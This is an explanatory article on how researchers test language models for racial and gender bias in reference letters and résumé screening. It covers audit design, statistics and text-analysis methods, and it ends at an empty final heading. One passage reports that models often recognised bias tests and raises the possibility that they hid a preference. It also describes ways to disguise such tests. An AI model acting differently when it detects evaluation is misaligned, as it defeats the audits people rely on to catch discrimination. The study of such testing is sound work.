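# Demographic bias in professional documents written or reviewed by language models

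## What counts as demographic bias in a professional document?

Demographic bias in a professional document is a difference in the text, or in a decision based on it, that results from the gender, race or background of the person concerned rather than from anything that person has done. Reference letters, résumés, appraisals, clinical notes and case records can all contain it. Social scientists have spent decades measuring this bias in how people write and judge such documents. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, language models have done some of this writing and judging.

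Suppose a manager asks a language model for a reference letter for a former employee. She gives the name Emily Walsh and lists two years as a shift supervisor, an associate degree, and good attendance. She then repeats the request with the name Lakisha Washington. A recruiter gives a model the same facts under each name and asks whether to call the applicant. If one letter praises leadership and the other a pleasant manner, or if the model recommends calling only one of the applicants, the name is the likely cause, since the manager and the recruiter changed nothing else.

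Researchers have tested language models for demographic bias both in writing documents and in scoring applicants. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, asked ChatGPT for reference letters for Kelly, a 22-year-old female student, and Joseph, a 22-year-old male student at the same university. In the paragraphs they print, Kelly is a "well-liked member" of her academic community and Joseph is a "natural leader". Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models pairs of applicant profiles with the same education, work history, age and gender. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview.

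One pair of letters is weak evidence of bias, because chance normally affects what a language model writes. A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to estimate which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and estimating again. Because the pick normally involves some chance, the same request sent twice yields two different letters, and a different word early on can change a whole paragraph. On the next attempt, the model might have described Kelly as the natural leader. A setting called temperature controls the amount of chance. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model takes the likeliest continuation every time and a repeated question should get the same answer. Researchers studying letters usually generate many for each group and compare the two sets.

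### The terms

Drafting means producing a document about or for a person, such as Kelly's letter. Reviewing means scoring, ranking, summarising or commenting on a document, and it includes deciding on the phone interview. The same model can do both for the same applicant.

A demographic cue is anything in a prompt or document that signals that a person belongs to a particular demographic group. Names are the usual cue in experiments, but pronouns, dialect and club memberships also work. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, for example, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) put LGBTQ school clubs on some fictitious résumés and they/them pronouns on others. Cues are rarely precise, since a first name can suggest social class or age as well as race, and a reader may miss the signal altogether.

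A stereotype is a general belief about what the members of a group are like. In *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009) stress that gender stereotypes are prescriptive as well as descriptive. People expect women to be kind, and may also judge a forceful woman more harshly. Much of the research on recommendation letters compares agentic language, which is about leading, achieving and deciding, with communal language, which is about helping, warmth and cooperation. Communal language can be flattering, as it is throughout Kelly's letter, and whether it hurts her depends on what the reader is hiring for.

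Bias can therefore cause representational harm, which lies in how a text portrays people, or allocative harm, which lies in who receives a job, a service or another benefit. Kelly's letter may cause representational harm, and a rejection by an automated screener may cause allocative harm. The letter can also cause allocative harm once a recruiter acts on it.

A document is biased when a demographic cue changes something in it without good reason. Some differences are harmless or even necessary. The pronouns in a letter have to change with the person, and a clinical note should record a patient's sex where it is relevant to the diagnosis.

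### Treating people alike and selecting them alike

US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from adverse impact, while everyday talk about bias treats them as one. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for one group under a procedure that the employer applies to everyone. Kline and colleagues illustrate the difference with two suits brought in 2019 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces these laws. In one, staff at two branches of a retail chain had told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. In the other, a trucking firm required all applicants to take a physical abilities test, and the agency alleged that the test had a disparate impact on women.

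Selection rates can differ between groups even when a model treats every applicant alike. For example, a model might screen 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, with instructions to advance everyone without an employment gap of more than six months. In the first group 70 people meet the rule, and in the second 42 do, perhaps because more of them took time out to raise children. The model applies the rule without error and would make the same decision on any résumé whatever the name. So there is no disparate treatment, and a name-swap test, which gives a model the same material twice and changes only the name or another cue, would find no difference. But the second group's selection rate of 42% is three-fifths of the first group's 70%, and US guidelines treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. Whether the rule is lawful then depends largely on whether the employer can show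 that the job requires it.

A screener can treat individuals unequally even when it advances men and women at the same overall rate, for example by preferring men for warehouse work and women for reception work. Kline and colleagues found something similar among human employers: men and women heard back equally often on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women.

A claimant does not need explicit evidence of an intent to discriminate, because a court can infer the motive from the difference in treatment. This helps claimants when the decision-maker is a program. An employer who marks down an individual because of a belief about the productivity of that person's group has engaged in disparate treatment, even if the belief is accurate on average. The same reasoning seems to apply to an employer whose model has learned the generalisation from its training text. However,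 Kline and colleagues doubt that statistical evidence from an experiment with fictitious applicants would be enough by itself to win a case.

Both legal terms fit drafting less well. A letter doesn't select anyone, so there is no selection rate until someone reads it and makes a decision. But if the letter changes with the name when the facts are otherwise identical, the fault is recognisably the same as disparate treatment.

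### How human employers respond to names

Bias in language models should be judged against bias in people. The standard way to measure human bias in hiring is the correspondence experiment, in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers and count the replies. They then calculate the callback gap, which is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups of applicants advance to the next hiring stage.

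For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés to an advertisement, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair. They took the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They excluded Maurice and Jerome because many people did not identify these names as Black, although they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

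In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, applicants with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as about eight extra years of experience. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white applicants but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black applicants, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Most employers showed no preference, largely because 83% of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone. About 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% the Black ones. A fair number of decisions therefore went against the average bias, even though it was strong, and anyone who tests a model should expect the same.

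Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that their experiment measures callbacks, not job offers or wages. They also note that it tests names rather than race itself, and that many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names.

Kline and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, starting in 2019 and pausing for several months during the pandemic. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Each job received up to eight applications, sent in pairs with one Black and one white name. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones, a gap of 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black contact rate. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers classified 23 firms as discriminating, with an expected error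 rate of at most 5%.

Gao and colleagues cite the same experiment for a gap of 1.6 points within employers, rather than the headline 2.1. The headline figure is the better one to compare with their audit, and the choice affects the conclusion. The oldest model they audited, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, which looks almost the same as the gap among large human employers if that gap is 2.1 points, but worse if it is 1.6.

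The fall from 3.20 points to 2.1 does not amount to a trend, because the two experiments covered different jobs, and Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may simply discriminate less. They also cite two other US studies, from 2015 and 2018, with gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points. The four gaps are fairly close in points but range from 9% to 50% in proportional terms, mostly because employers in some experiments called back far more people than in others. The same arithmetic applies to models, some of which return a yes for nearly everyone, so one system's gap can look quite different in points and in per cent.

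### Wording in letters that people write

Whether people describe men and women differently in recommendation letters is less settled. Madera and colleagues analysed 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in one US psychology department between 1998 and 2006. They counted words from fixed lists and controlled for publications, honours, teaching and similar measures of achievement. Letters for women contained more communal adjectives, and letters for men more agentic ones. The applicant's gender made no significant difference on a broader index of agentic vocabulary, which included words such as "earn", "know" and "think". The differences rest on few words, since communal adjectives made up about 0.7% of the text, or three or four words in a 500-word letter. They may still matter, because in a second study six psychology professors gave the more communal letters lower ratings for hireability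 after the researchers had removed names and gendered pronouns.

A later, larger study did not find the pattern. Bernstein, Macy and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Particle Physics and Social Science Recommendations*, examined 2,206 letters from 2011 to 2017. They expected more bias in physics, where women are scarce, but letters in neither field described women as more communal or less agentic than men. Writers called female physicists "brilliant" nearly three times as often as male ones. An open-ended search beyond the standard word lists found differences that favoured men in particle physics and women in social science. The physics sample included only 39 women, so its results are less certain than the total number of letters suggests.

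*How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern in economics. The study sorted 8,624 recommendation letters for new PhDs by what the closing paragraph emphasized. Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get a letter that stressed ability, and between 2.3 and 2.8 points more likely to get one that stressed hard work. Senior writers accounted for these differences. Even so, women in the sample found better posts than men overall, and in the accompanying experiments recruiters tended to prefer a woman to a man with identical characteristics. Portrayal and allocation can therefore favor different groups.

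Bias can also lie in what a writer leaves out. *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 600,000 US college applications with their counsellor letters. According to the University of Maryland's summary, *Black, Hispanic, First-Gen Students Receive Shorter Letters of Recommendation*, letters for students of colour, first-generation students and poorer students were often shorter than those for students at private schools and contained less about intellectual promise. This gap need not come from prejudice, because a counsellor with hundreds of students may have little time for any of them.

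The men and women in all these studies of real letters are different people, so controls cannot fully rule out that they deserved different letters. With a model, a researcher can avoid this problem by having it write about the same person twice, once as a man and once as a woman. But human letters still provide no single standard to compare the model with. A model that writes warmer letters for women could be matching the letters from one psychology department while showing more bias than the letters from physicists.

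### How widely employers use models

Surveys of AI use measure different things, and their results differ widely. SHRM (2026), the US professional association for human resources, found that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, more than in any other area of human resources. Common uses include writing job advertisements and screening résumés. Large employers adopt AI more readily and receive more applications, so the share of applicants who encounter AI is probably higher than 27%. In *When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel*, Liu, Eaton and colleagues (2026) describe AI use among New Jersey employers as modest, and higher for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones.

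Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) puts the share of US employers with AI screening tools at 90%. Much of the difference from SHRM's figure probably comes from how these tools are defined, since software that sorts and ranks applicants is older than language models and often works without one. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates from the text of LinkedIn job postings that models had written or altered about 3% of their content after ChatGPT's release. Researchers can't make the same estimate for most reference letters, appraisals and case notes because, unlike job postings, these are kept in private files.

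## How do researchers test whether a name changes a model's output?

A name-swap test is a correspondence experiment in which a model replaces the employer. Unlike an experiment on employers, it can cover tens of thousands of applications without wasting any recruiter's time, and it can use exactly the same résumé under both names, which a human recruiter would notice. Researchers find it hard to make sure that only the name could have caused a change, and then to tell a real pattern from chance.

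### Choosing the documents and the cue

The documents can be real or synthetic. In *JobFair*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) took 300 real résumés from a public collection, 100 each from healthcare, finance and construction, and removed the names and anything else that hinted at gender. Real résumés are closer to what screeners read, but a public collection may be in a model's training data, and some hints of the original person can remain after editing. Gao and colleagues instead built synthetic profiles, taking schools and past employers from databases and matching them to the area and industry of each vacancy.

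Many researchers now use language models to write the résumés, but a model that writes one résumé for a man and another for a woman might make one slightly better qualified. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, first generate a résumé with no identity, then add the identity cue in a separate step with instructions to leave the qualifications unchanged. They also recommend using models from different families to write and score the résumés, since a model may prefer its own style.

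Researchers usually use names to signal race and gender, but names can also suggest class and age. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) showed ten volunteers the 30 names from their test without résumés. The volunteers identified the intended race every time. They also read the Black-coded names as lower in social status in 56% of ratings and the white-coded names in none, and they rated the Black-coded names as less familiar (3.01 against 3.95 on a five-point scale). In 95% of ratings, they took the Hispanic-coded names to belong to people born abroad. The sample was small and the researchers recruited the volunteers themselves, but the pattern is strong.

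The rarity of a name may affect a model in a way that it doesn't affect a person. A model reads text in units called tokens, and a common name is often a single token while a rarer one is split into several. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) maps which first names are single tokens in twelve systems, by the race and gender associated with each name. A model that marks down Lakisha Washington may therefore be responding to her race, her presumed class or the rarity of her name. The distinction matters more for explaining a gap than for finding one, because the applicant loses the interview in each case.

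Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving names out and adding a line that read "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female". That isolates gender, but few real résumés contain such a line, and a model may react to it differently than to a name. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The researchers signalled race through first names, African American dialect, earlier conversations with Black or white users, or an explicit statement, and measured how far each cue shifted a model's answers from those it gave with no cue. The shifts for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the kind of cue was the same, while shifts from different kinds of cue for the same race had a correlation of only about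 0.66. In legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favoured Black users and others suggested the opposite. A test that uses only names therefore can't show how a model treats race in general.

### Asking the question

The prompt has to stay the same for every applicant. Gao and colleagues told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no". They then gave it the firm, job title, location and date of a real vacancy, followed by one applicant's profile. The two profiles in a pair went into separate prompts, so no prompt contained both names. There were four pairs for each of 6,006 vacancies, which made 24,024 pairs, or 48,048 questions per model.

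Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. The hardware and software that run the model can still introduce small variations, so they ran every request twice with the same name. The difference between the two runs is the noise floor, and researchers can attribute a change in the output to the name only if swapping names changes it by more than that.

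Even this comparison can mislead. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread of scores across six demographic groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are further apart, on average, than two random numbers are. For normally distributed scores, the ratio is about 2.25 even without bias, so almost all of their result came from comparing six scores with two.

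### Counting the answers

Each pair has four possible outcomes: the model says yes to both applicants, no to both, yes only to the white-coded name, or yes only to the Black-coded name. When it treats both applicants alike, their answers cancel out. The callback gap therefore depends only on the discordant pairs, in which the two versions receive different decisions. If b is the number of pairs that favour the white-coded name alone, c the number that favour the Black-coded name alone, and n the number of all pairs, then

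callback gap = 100 × (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Gao and colleagues counted 953 pairs of the first kind and 443 of the second. The difference of 510, divided by 24,024, gives a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-coded names.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, shows whether chance could produce a gap like this. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is

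(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. The 1 in the formula is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. For comparison, 1,396 fair coin tosses should give about 698 heads, and rarely more than 40 above or below that, while the corresponding count for GPT-3.5-turbo was 953.

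The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but these are not quite, because four of them share each vacancy. A vacancy that leads the model to favour one group might do so in all four pairs. If the four always came out alike, the audit would in effect contain 6,006 observations instead of 24,024, and the true margin of error would be twice as wide as the simple calculation gives. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by clustering their errors, which means treating the vacancy as the unit. They recalculated the gap 2,000 times, each time using 6,006 vacancies drawn at random from their own list, with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Treating every pair as independent gives the same interval, but they couldn't have known that in advance.

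Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. If none of fourteen models were biased and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about one in two. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the study by Gao and colleagues, two models had gaps of about 0.4 points that were significant before the correction but not after it. This correction is strict and can discard real effects, so Yashwant and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for their 90 tests. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant.

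No statistical correction helps if a researcher tries several prompts and sets of names and reports only the most striking result. Researchers can best prevent this by choosing the main test before they collect any data.

### How many pairs are enough?

The number of pairs that a test needs depends mostly on the size of the gap, and also on how often the two answers differ. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare Paired Proportions* gives a formula that R. J. Connor published in 1987. For a test at the 5% level that should detect a real gap four times out of five, it simplifies to roughly

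pairs needed = 7.85 × share of discordant pairs / gap²

If 6% of pairs are discordant and the true gap is 2 points, a study needs 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,200 pairs. If 3% are discordant and the gap is 0.4 points, it needs about 14,700, or about 26,000 with the Bonferroni correction for fourteen models. Gao and colleagues had slightly fewer than 26,000, so it is not very surprising that their two smallest significant gaps didn't survive the correction. Their loss of significance is weak evidence that those gaps were false.

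Someone who changes the name in a chatbot request and posts the two answers as proof of bias has run the same test with only one pair. Even GPT-3.5-turbo, which clearly preferred white-coded names, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. When its answers differed, they favoured the Black-coded name nearly a third of the time. A single pair would therefore most likely show no difference, and if it did show one, it could easily suggest the opposite bias.

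In longer texts, ordinary variation in wording also makes the effect of a name harder to detect. When Nghiem and colleagues had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries, swapping the name changed the wording only slightly more than repeating the request with the same name. People are also more likely to post a striking contrast than a dull one, so the screenshots that circulate are a biased sample of those people take.

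### Order and ties

Many screening tools compare applicants with each other, and this question format may introduce error. Martin Lukk reported in 2026 that models favoured minority claimants for charitable aid when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side. If the format alone can reverse the direction of bias, it could also explain many of the contradictory findings about hiring.

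Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this in hiring, lending and medical triage with a preregistered audit, choosing the main test before collecting data. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, or ranked four applicants with ties allowed. The audit did not find the reversal, and none of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In hiring, the callback gap between Black-coded and white-coded names was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

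A null result is informative only if the test could have detected an effect. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their method found them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero. For hiring, they collected extra data and could rule out a ranking penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 places, but they couldn't rule out penalties of that size in lending or triage. Their audit is good evidence against large name effects in these five models under short, plain prompts, but much weaker evidence against small effects.

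The order of the list did affect the rankings. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, about twice the effect of any demographic group, although the data were too noisy to show that the order effect was reliably larger. Order can also favor the later applicant. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) gave four models pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger, and all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, that model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time. An audit that always put the white-coded name first could therefore mistake an order effect for racial bias in either direction, depending on the model.

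Researchers usually control for option order by running every comparison in both orders. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did this in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* with twelve models, most of them built to return a decision and a probability instead of text. Swapping the options changed between 0% and 72.6% of a model's choices, depending on the model.

The order of the résumés matters most when a model has no good reason to prefer either applicant and the prompt forbids a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) pairs of résumés that were identical except that one included a section on activities and interests, often with hints of an ethnic background. When the models had to choose, the results implied a selection-rate ratio of 0.39 relative to Anglo applicants, far below the four-fifths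 threshold. When the prompt allowed ties, seven of the nine models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. The forced choices had mostly reflected a preference for the résumé that came first and, to some extent, for the one with more content.

Forced-choice tests can still be useful. A recruiter with five interview slots has to break ties somehow, and if a tool breaks them in favour of one group, people in the other group lose interviews. But the test should list each group first equally often, and its result shows how the model breaks ties, which may not be how it ranks applicants who differ in more than their names.

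### Wording, and whether the model recognises a test

Changing the prompt can also affect the results, though not every change does. Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions in two ways, and at first the results seemed to reverse, with Black-named applicants losing 0.32 points on the five-point scale. This happened because their schedule had assigned weaker applications to the Black-coded names. When they compared the same applications under each wording, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. A name-swap test can easily end up comparing applications of different quality, even when researchers are looking for this mistake.

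Adding realistic detail to a prompt seems to matter more than rephrasing it. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which such detail produced gaps of up to 12 points. According to Morla and colleagues, the same study found that instructions to avoid bias worked in bare prompts but not in prompts with realistic context. Most audits use short prompts, so they may understate the gaps in a working tool, whose prompt usually describes the company and the job.

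Models may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model, in a new session, a request it had answered earlier and asked what the request had been for. When the request contained one application under four names associated with different races, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so equally often when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the models apparently recognised the test by the repetition rather than the mention of race. They gave all four copies equal marks in every set, whichever detail varied, so it is impossible to tell whether they were hiding a preference or simply marking equal applications equally.

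Researchers have two ways to make a bias test harder for a model to recognize. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their rankings by mixing applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and each place in the list. The models identified only 2% of these rankings as bias tests. The other way is to show one applicant at a time, as Gao and colleagues did. In Vohra and Ravikiran's version of that design, no model's response mentioned unprompted that it was a test of bias.

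Multiple-choice questions may inflate the rate at which models appear to recognize a bias test. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as one of five possible answers, the models chose it for 70% of the disguised rankings and for 74% of similar rankings that contained no demographic contrast.

### Can the model find the better applicant?

A name-swap test doesn't measure how well a model judges applicants. A screener that accepted everyone would show no gap between names, and one that chose at random would show none on average. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a test of judgment in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They took 186 real job descriptions and had models write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger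 versions by adding the same number of preferred ones. The stronger résumé has everything the weaker one has and more, so the model should choose it. When two applicants are equally qualified, the model should decline to choose.

When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one in 87% of pairs written by one model and 93% of those written by another. GPT-4o-mini scored 50% and 59%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 99%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 86% and 97%. In most errors, the model failed to choose an applicant rather than choosing the weaker one. These scores are probably optimistic, because the models scored an average of 9 points lower on real résumés.

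The two halves of the test can give opposite impressions of the same model. When comparing software engineers, Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose between equal applicants 96% of the time. Judged on that result alone, it would have looked like one of the best models in the study. But it identified the better of two unequal applicants only 72% of the time, mainly because it declined to choose there too.

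Yes-or-no answers can also hide a model's failure to distinguish between applicants. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, and the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. Yet when asked for a decision, the model shortlisted every version every time. If losing three required qualifications doesn't change the decision, a name is unlikely to change it either, so a callback gap of zero would reveal little about how the model treats applicants nearer the cut-off.

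A more demanding test of bias uses applicants with unequal qualifications. Researchers give the stronger résumé to one group, then to the other, and compare the errors. A screener biased against Black applicants would choose a weaker white applicant over a stronger Black one more often than the reverse. Castleman and colleagues ran this test and found that their models overrated weaker applicants at similar rates across race and gender.

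## How is a stereotype measured in free text?

Because a reference letter has no yes-or-no outcome to count, researchers have to turn each text into numbers before they can compare letters for men with letters for women. Any difference those numbers don't measure will be missed, however large. The four main methods are counting words from a fixed list, comparing how often single words occur, training a program to label the tone of each sentence, and training a program to guess the person's group from the text.

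### Counting words from a list

The simplest measure is a word list. The researcher lists words that express some quality, such as leadership or warmth, and counts how many of them a letter contains. The most widely used program is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC). According to LIWC's *How It Works*, the program comes with more than 100 lists, compares every word in a text with each list, and reports the matches as a percentage of all words. An 80-word paragraph with eight words on the achievement list scores 10% for achievement. Researchers can also add their own lists. In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) built lists of agentic and communal words from a review of research on letters written by people, and applied them to 1,400 letters from ChatGPT.

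The method takes little work and is repeatable, and anyone can look up which words counted. But category names can be misleading. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) prints some of the words on LIWC's achievement list, including "diligent" and "effort". A count of achievement words could therefore miss the contrast between praise for ability and praise for hard work that Hochleitner and colleagues found in economics.

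LIWC also scores "clout", or confidence and status. It adds up words such as "we" and "you" and references to other people, and subtracts words such as "I" and "not". Kaplan and colleagues found more clout in the letters for women under five of their six prompts, and suggested that ChatGPT had picked up a paternalistic tone. A simpler explanation may be that the women's letters also had more references to people, such as "family" and "friend", under five of the six prompts, which raises the clout score by itself. LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench* warns that a few words often account for most of a category's score, which is a good reason to check the words before interpreting the total.

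A word count also ignores context. "She was a leader", "she was never a leader" and "she assisted our team leader" all contain the same agentic word, though in the last it describes someone else. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient, and effective*, checked LIWC's counts by hand on posts by eight users of a white nationalist forum. In the worst category for false matches, only 49.6% of the words LIWC had counted belonged there. In the worst category for omissions, it found only 41.7% of the words it should have counted. Reference letters are probably easier for LIWC than forum posts, but they also contain negations and mentions of other people. Such errors matter less if they are equally common in letters for men and for women, because they then obscure a real difference rather than create a false one.

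### Comparing single words

A fixed list can't reveal a difference in a word that nobody thought to put on it. Many researchers therefore compare the frequency of every word in the two sets of letters, usually with an odds ratio. The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of times any other word occurs. Suppose that "leader" makes up 60 of 10,000 words in letters for men and 40 of 10,000 in letters for women. Then

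odds ratio = (60 / 9,940) / (40 / 9,960) ≈ 1.5

A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the word is more common in letters for women. Wan and colleagues calculated this ratio separately for nouns and adjectives in their ChatGPT letters and listed the words with the highest and lowest values.

Rare words tend to dominate such lists. If "trailblazer" occurs three times in the letters for men and once in those for women, its odds ratio is 3, twice that of "leader". One more use in a woman's letter would cut it to 1.5. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, found the same problem in US Senate speeches about abortion. The odds ratio of Republican to Democratic use was 5.4 for "baby" and its variants, which makes sense, but 7.4 for "April". Requiring a minimum number of uses doesn't help much, because words that barely meet the minimum then fill the top of the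 list.

Monroe and colleagues recommend ranking words by how far the ratio exceeds what chance would produce. They take the natural logarithm of the odds ratio and divide it by its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance. For words that make up a small part of the text, this is roughly

z = ln(odds ratio) / √(1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the numbers of uses in the two sets. For "leader", z is 0.41 / 0.20, or about 2.0. For "trailblazer" it is 1.10 / 1.15, or just under 1, so "leader" now ranks well above it. They also recommend a prior, which in effect adds some imaginary uses of each word to both sets, in proportion to how common the word normally is. The prior pulls every ratio towards 1, and it gives a finite value to words that one group never receives. *Marked Pedagogies* shows that researchers still use this approach: *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) compares model-written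 feedback on student essays, and counts a word as distinctive if it has at least 30 uses and a z above 1.96 in either direction.

A threshold of 1.96 is right for testing one word, but a large set of letters may contain 5,000 different words. At the 5% level, up to 250 of them would look significant even if the model wrote about men and women in the same way. With a Bonferroni correction for 5,000 tests, a word needs a z of about 4.4. "Leader" would fall short with 60 uses against 40, but in ten times as much text, 600 uses against 400 would give a z of 6.3 and pass. Even the corrected test is too lenient, because the formula treats every word as a separate observation, and a word used once in a letter may well appear there again. It is safer to count the letters that contain the word, or to resample whole letters, as Gao and colleagues did with vacancies.

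Word lists raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Mao and colleagues had ChatGPT write 30 pairs of letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training, changing only the name and pronouns. They compared the pairs on 30 LIWC measures, plus two counts of gendered words as a check. Three of the 30 differences were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce one or two, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. In a second round they named every applicant Alex and varied only the pronouns. All three differences disappeared, and a new one appeared in another category. These results look more like chance than the systematic gender differences that Mao and colleagues conclude are present in ChatGPT's letters. Kaplan and colleagues did correct for multiple tests, and many of their differences remained significant, though the one in agentic language changed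 direction with the prompt.

### Training a program to recognise tone

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and then labels new text. It might detect the leadership in "when the system failed, she had everyone back at work by noon", which a word list or an odds ratio would miss because no single word in the sentence is agentic. Wan and colleagues used classifiers to estimate the share of sentences in each letter that were formal, positive or agentic, and then compared the shares for men and women.

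The result depends on the classifier's accuracy. Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, found that the agency classifier from the 2023 study labelled only 66% of their test sentences correctly, when guessing would get about half. To train a better one, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite each of a set of sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version. Two native English speakers labelled the results, and the researchers removed the ambiguous ones, which left 3,724 sentences. Because each original sentence supplied both versions, the classifier could not learn from the labels that sentences about men are agentic. The new classifier got 92% right. Matching words from lists got 47%, and a program that only distinguished positive from negative sentences got 52%.

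The 92% probably overstates how well the classifier works on letters. The test sentences came from the same process as the training sentences, in which GPT-3.5 wrote each sentence to be either agentic or communal. Letters also contain sentences that are neither, such as "she reported to me for two years", which a classifier with only two labels must mislabel. The comparison also puts word lists at a disadvantage, since a single sentence often contains no listed word while a whole letter usually contains several.

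Some researchers now ask a general language model to judge the tone instead of training a classifier. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to write persuasive messages to a male or female coworker, sibling or other recipient. GPT-4o then compared the two messages in each pair on 19 qualities, once in each order. With every model, the messages to women were warmer and more communal, and those to men were more direct and agentic.

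A model used as a judge may itself reproduce the stereotype, rating a message as warmer because the recipient is a woman. Pauli and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the gendered words replaced by neutral ones, and the pattern across the 19 qualities barely changed (a correlation of 0.99). A second judge model, from a different developer, produced a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.85 for messages. Human annotators also found the messages to women warmer. The researchers ran these checks on the output of only one of the 13 models. The finding also may not apply to letters about women, because the study tested messages written to them. Anyone who uses a model to judge the tone of letters should still run the same checks.

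### Guessing the group from the text

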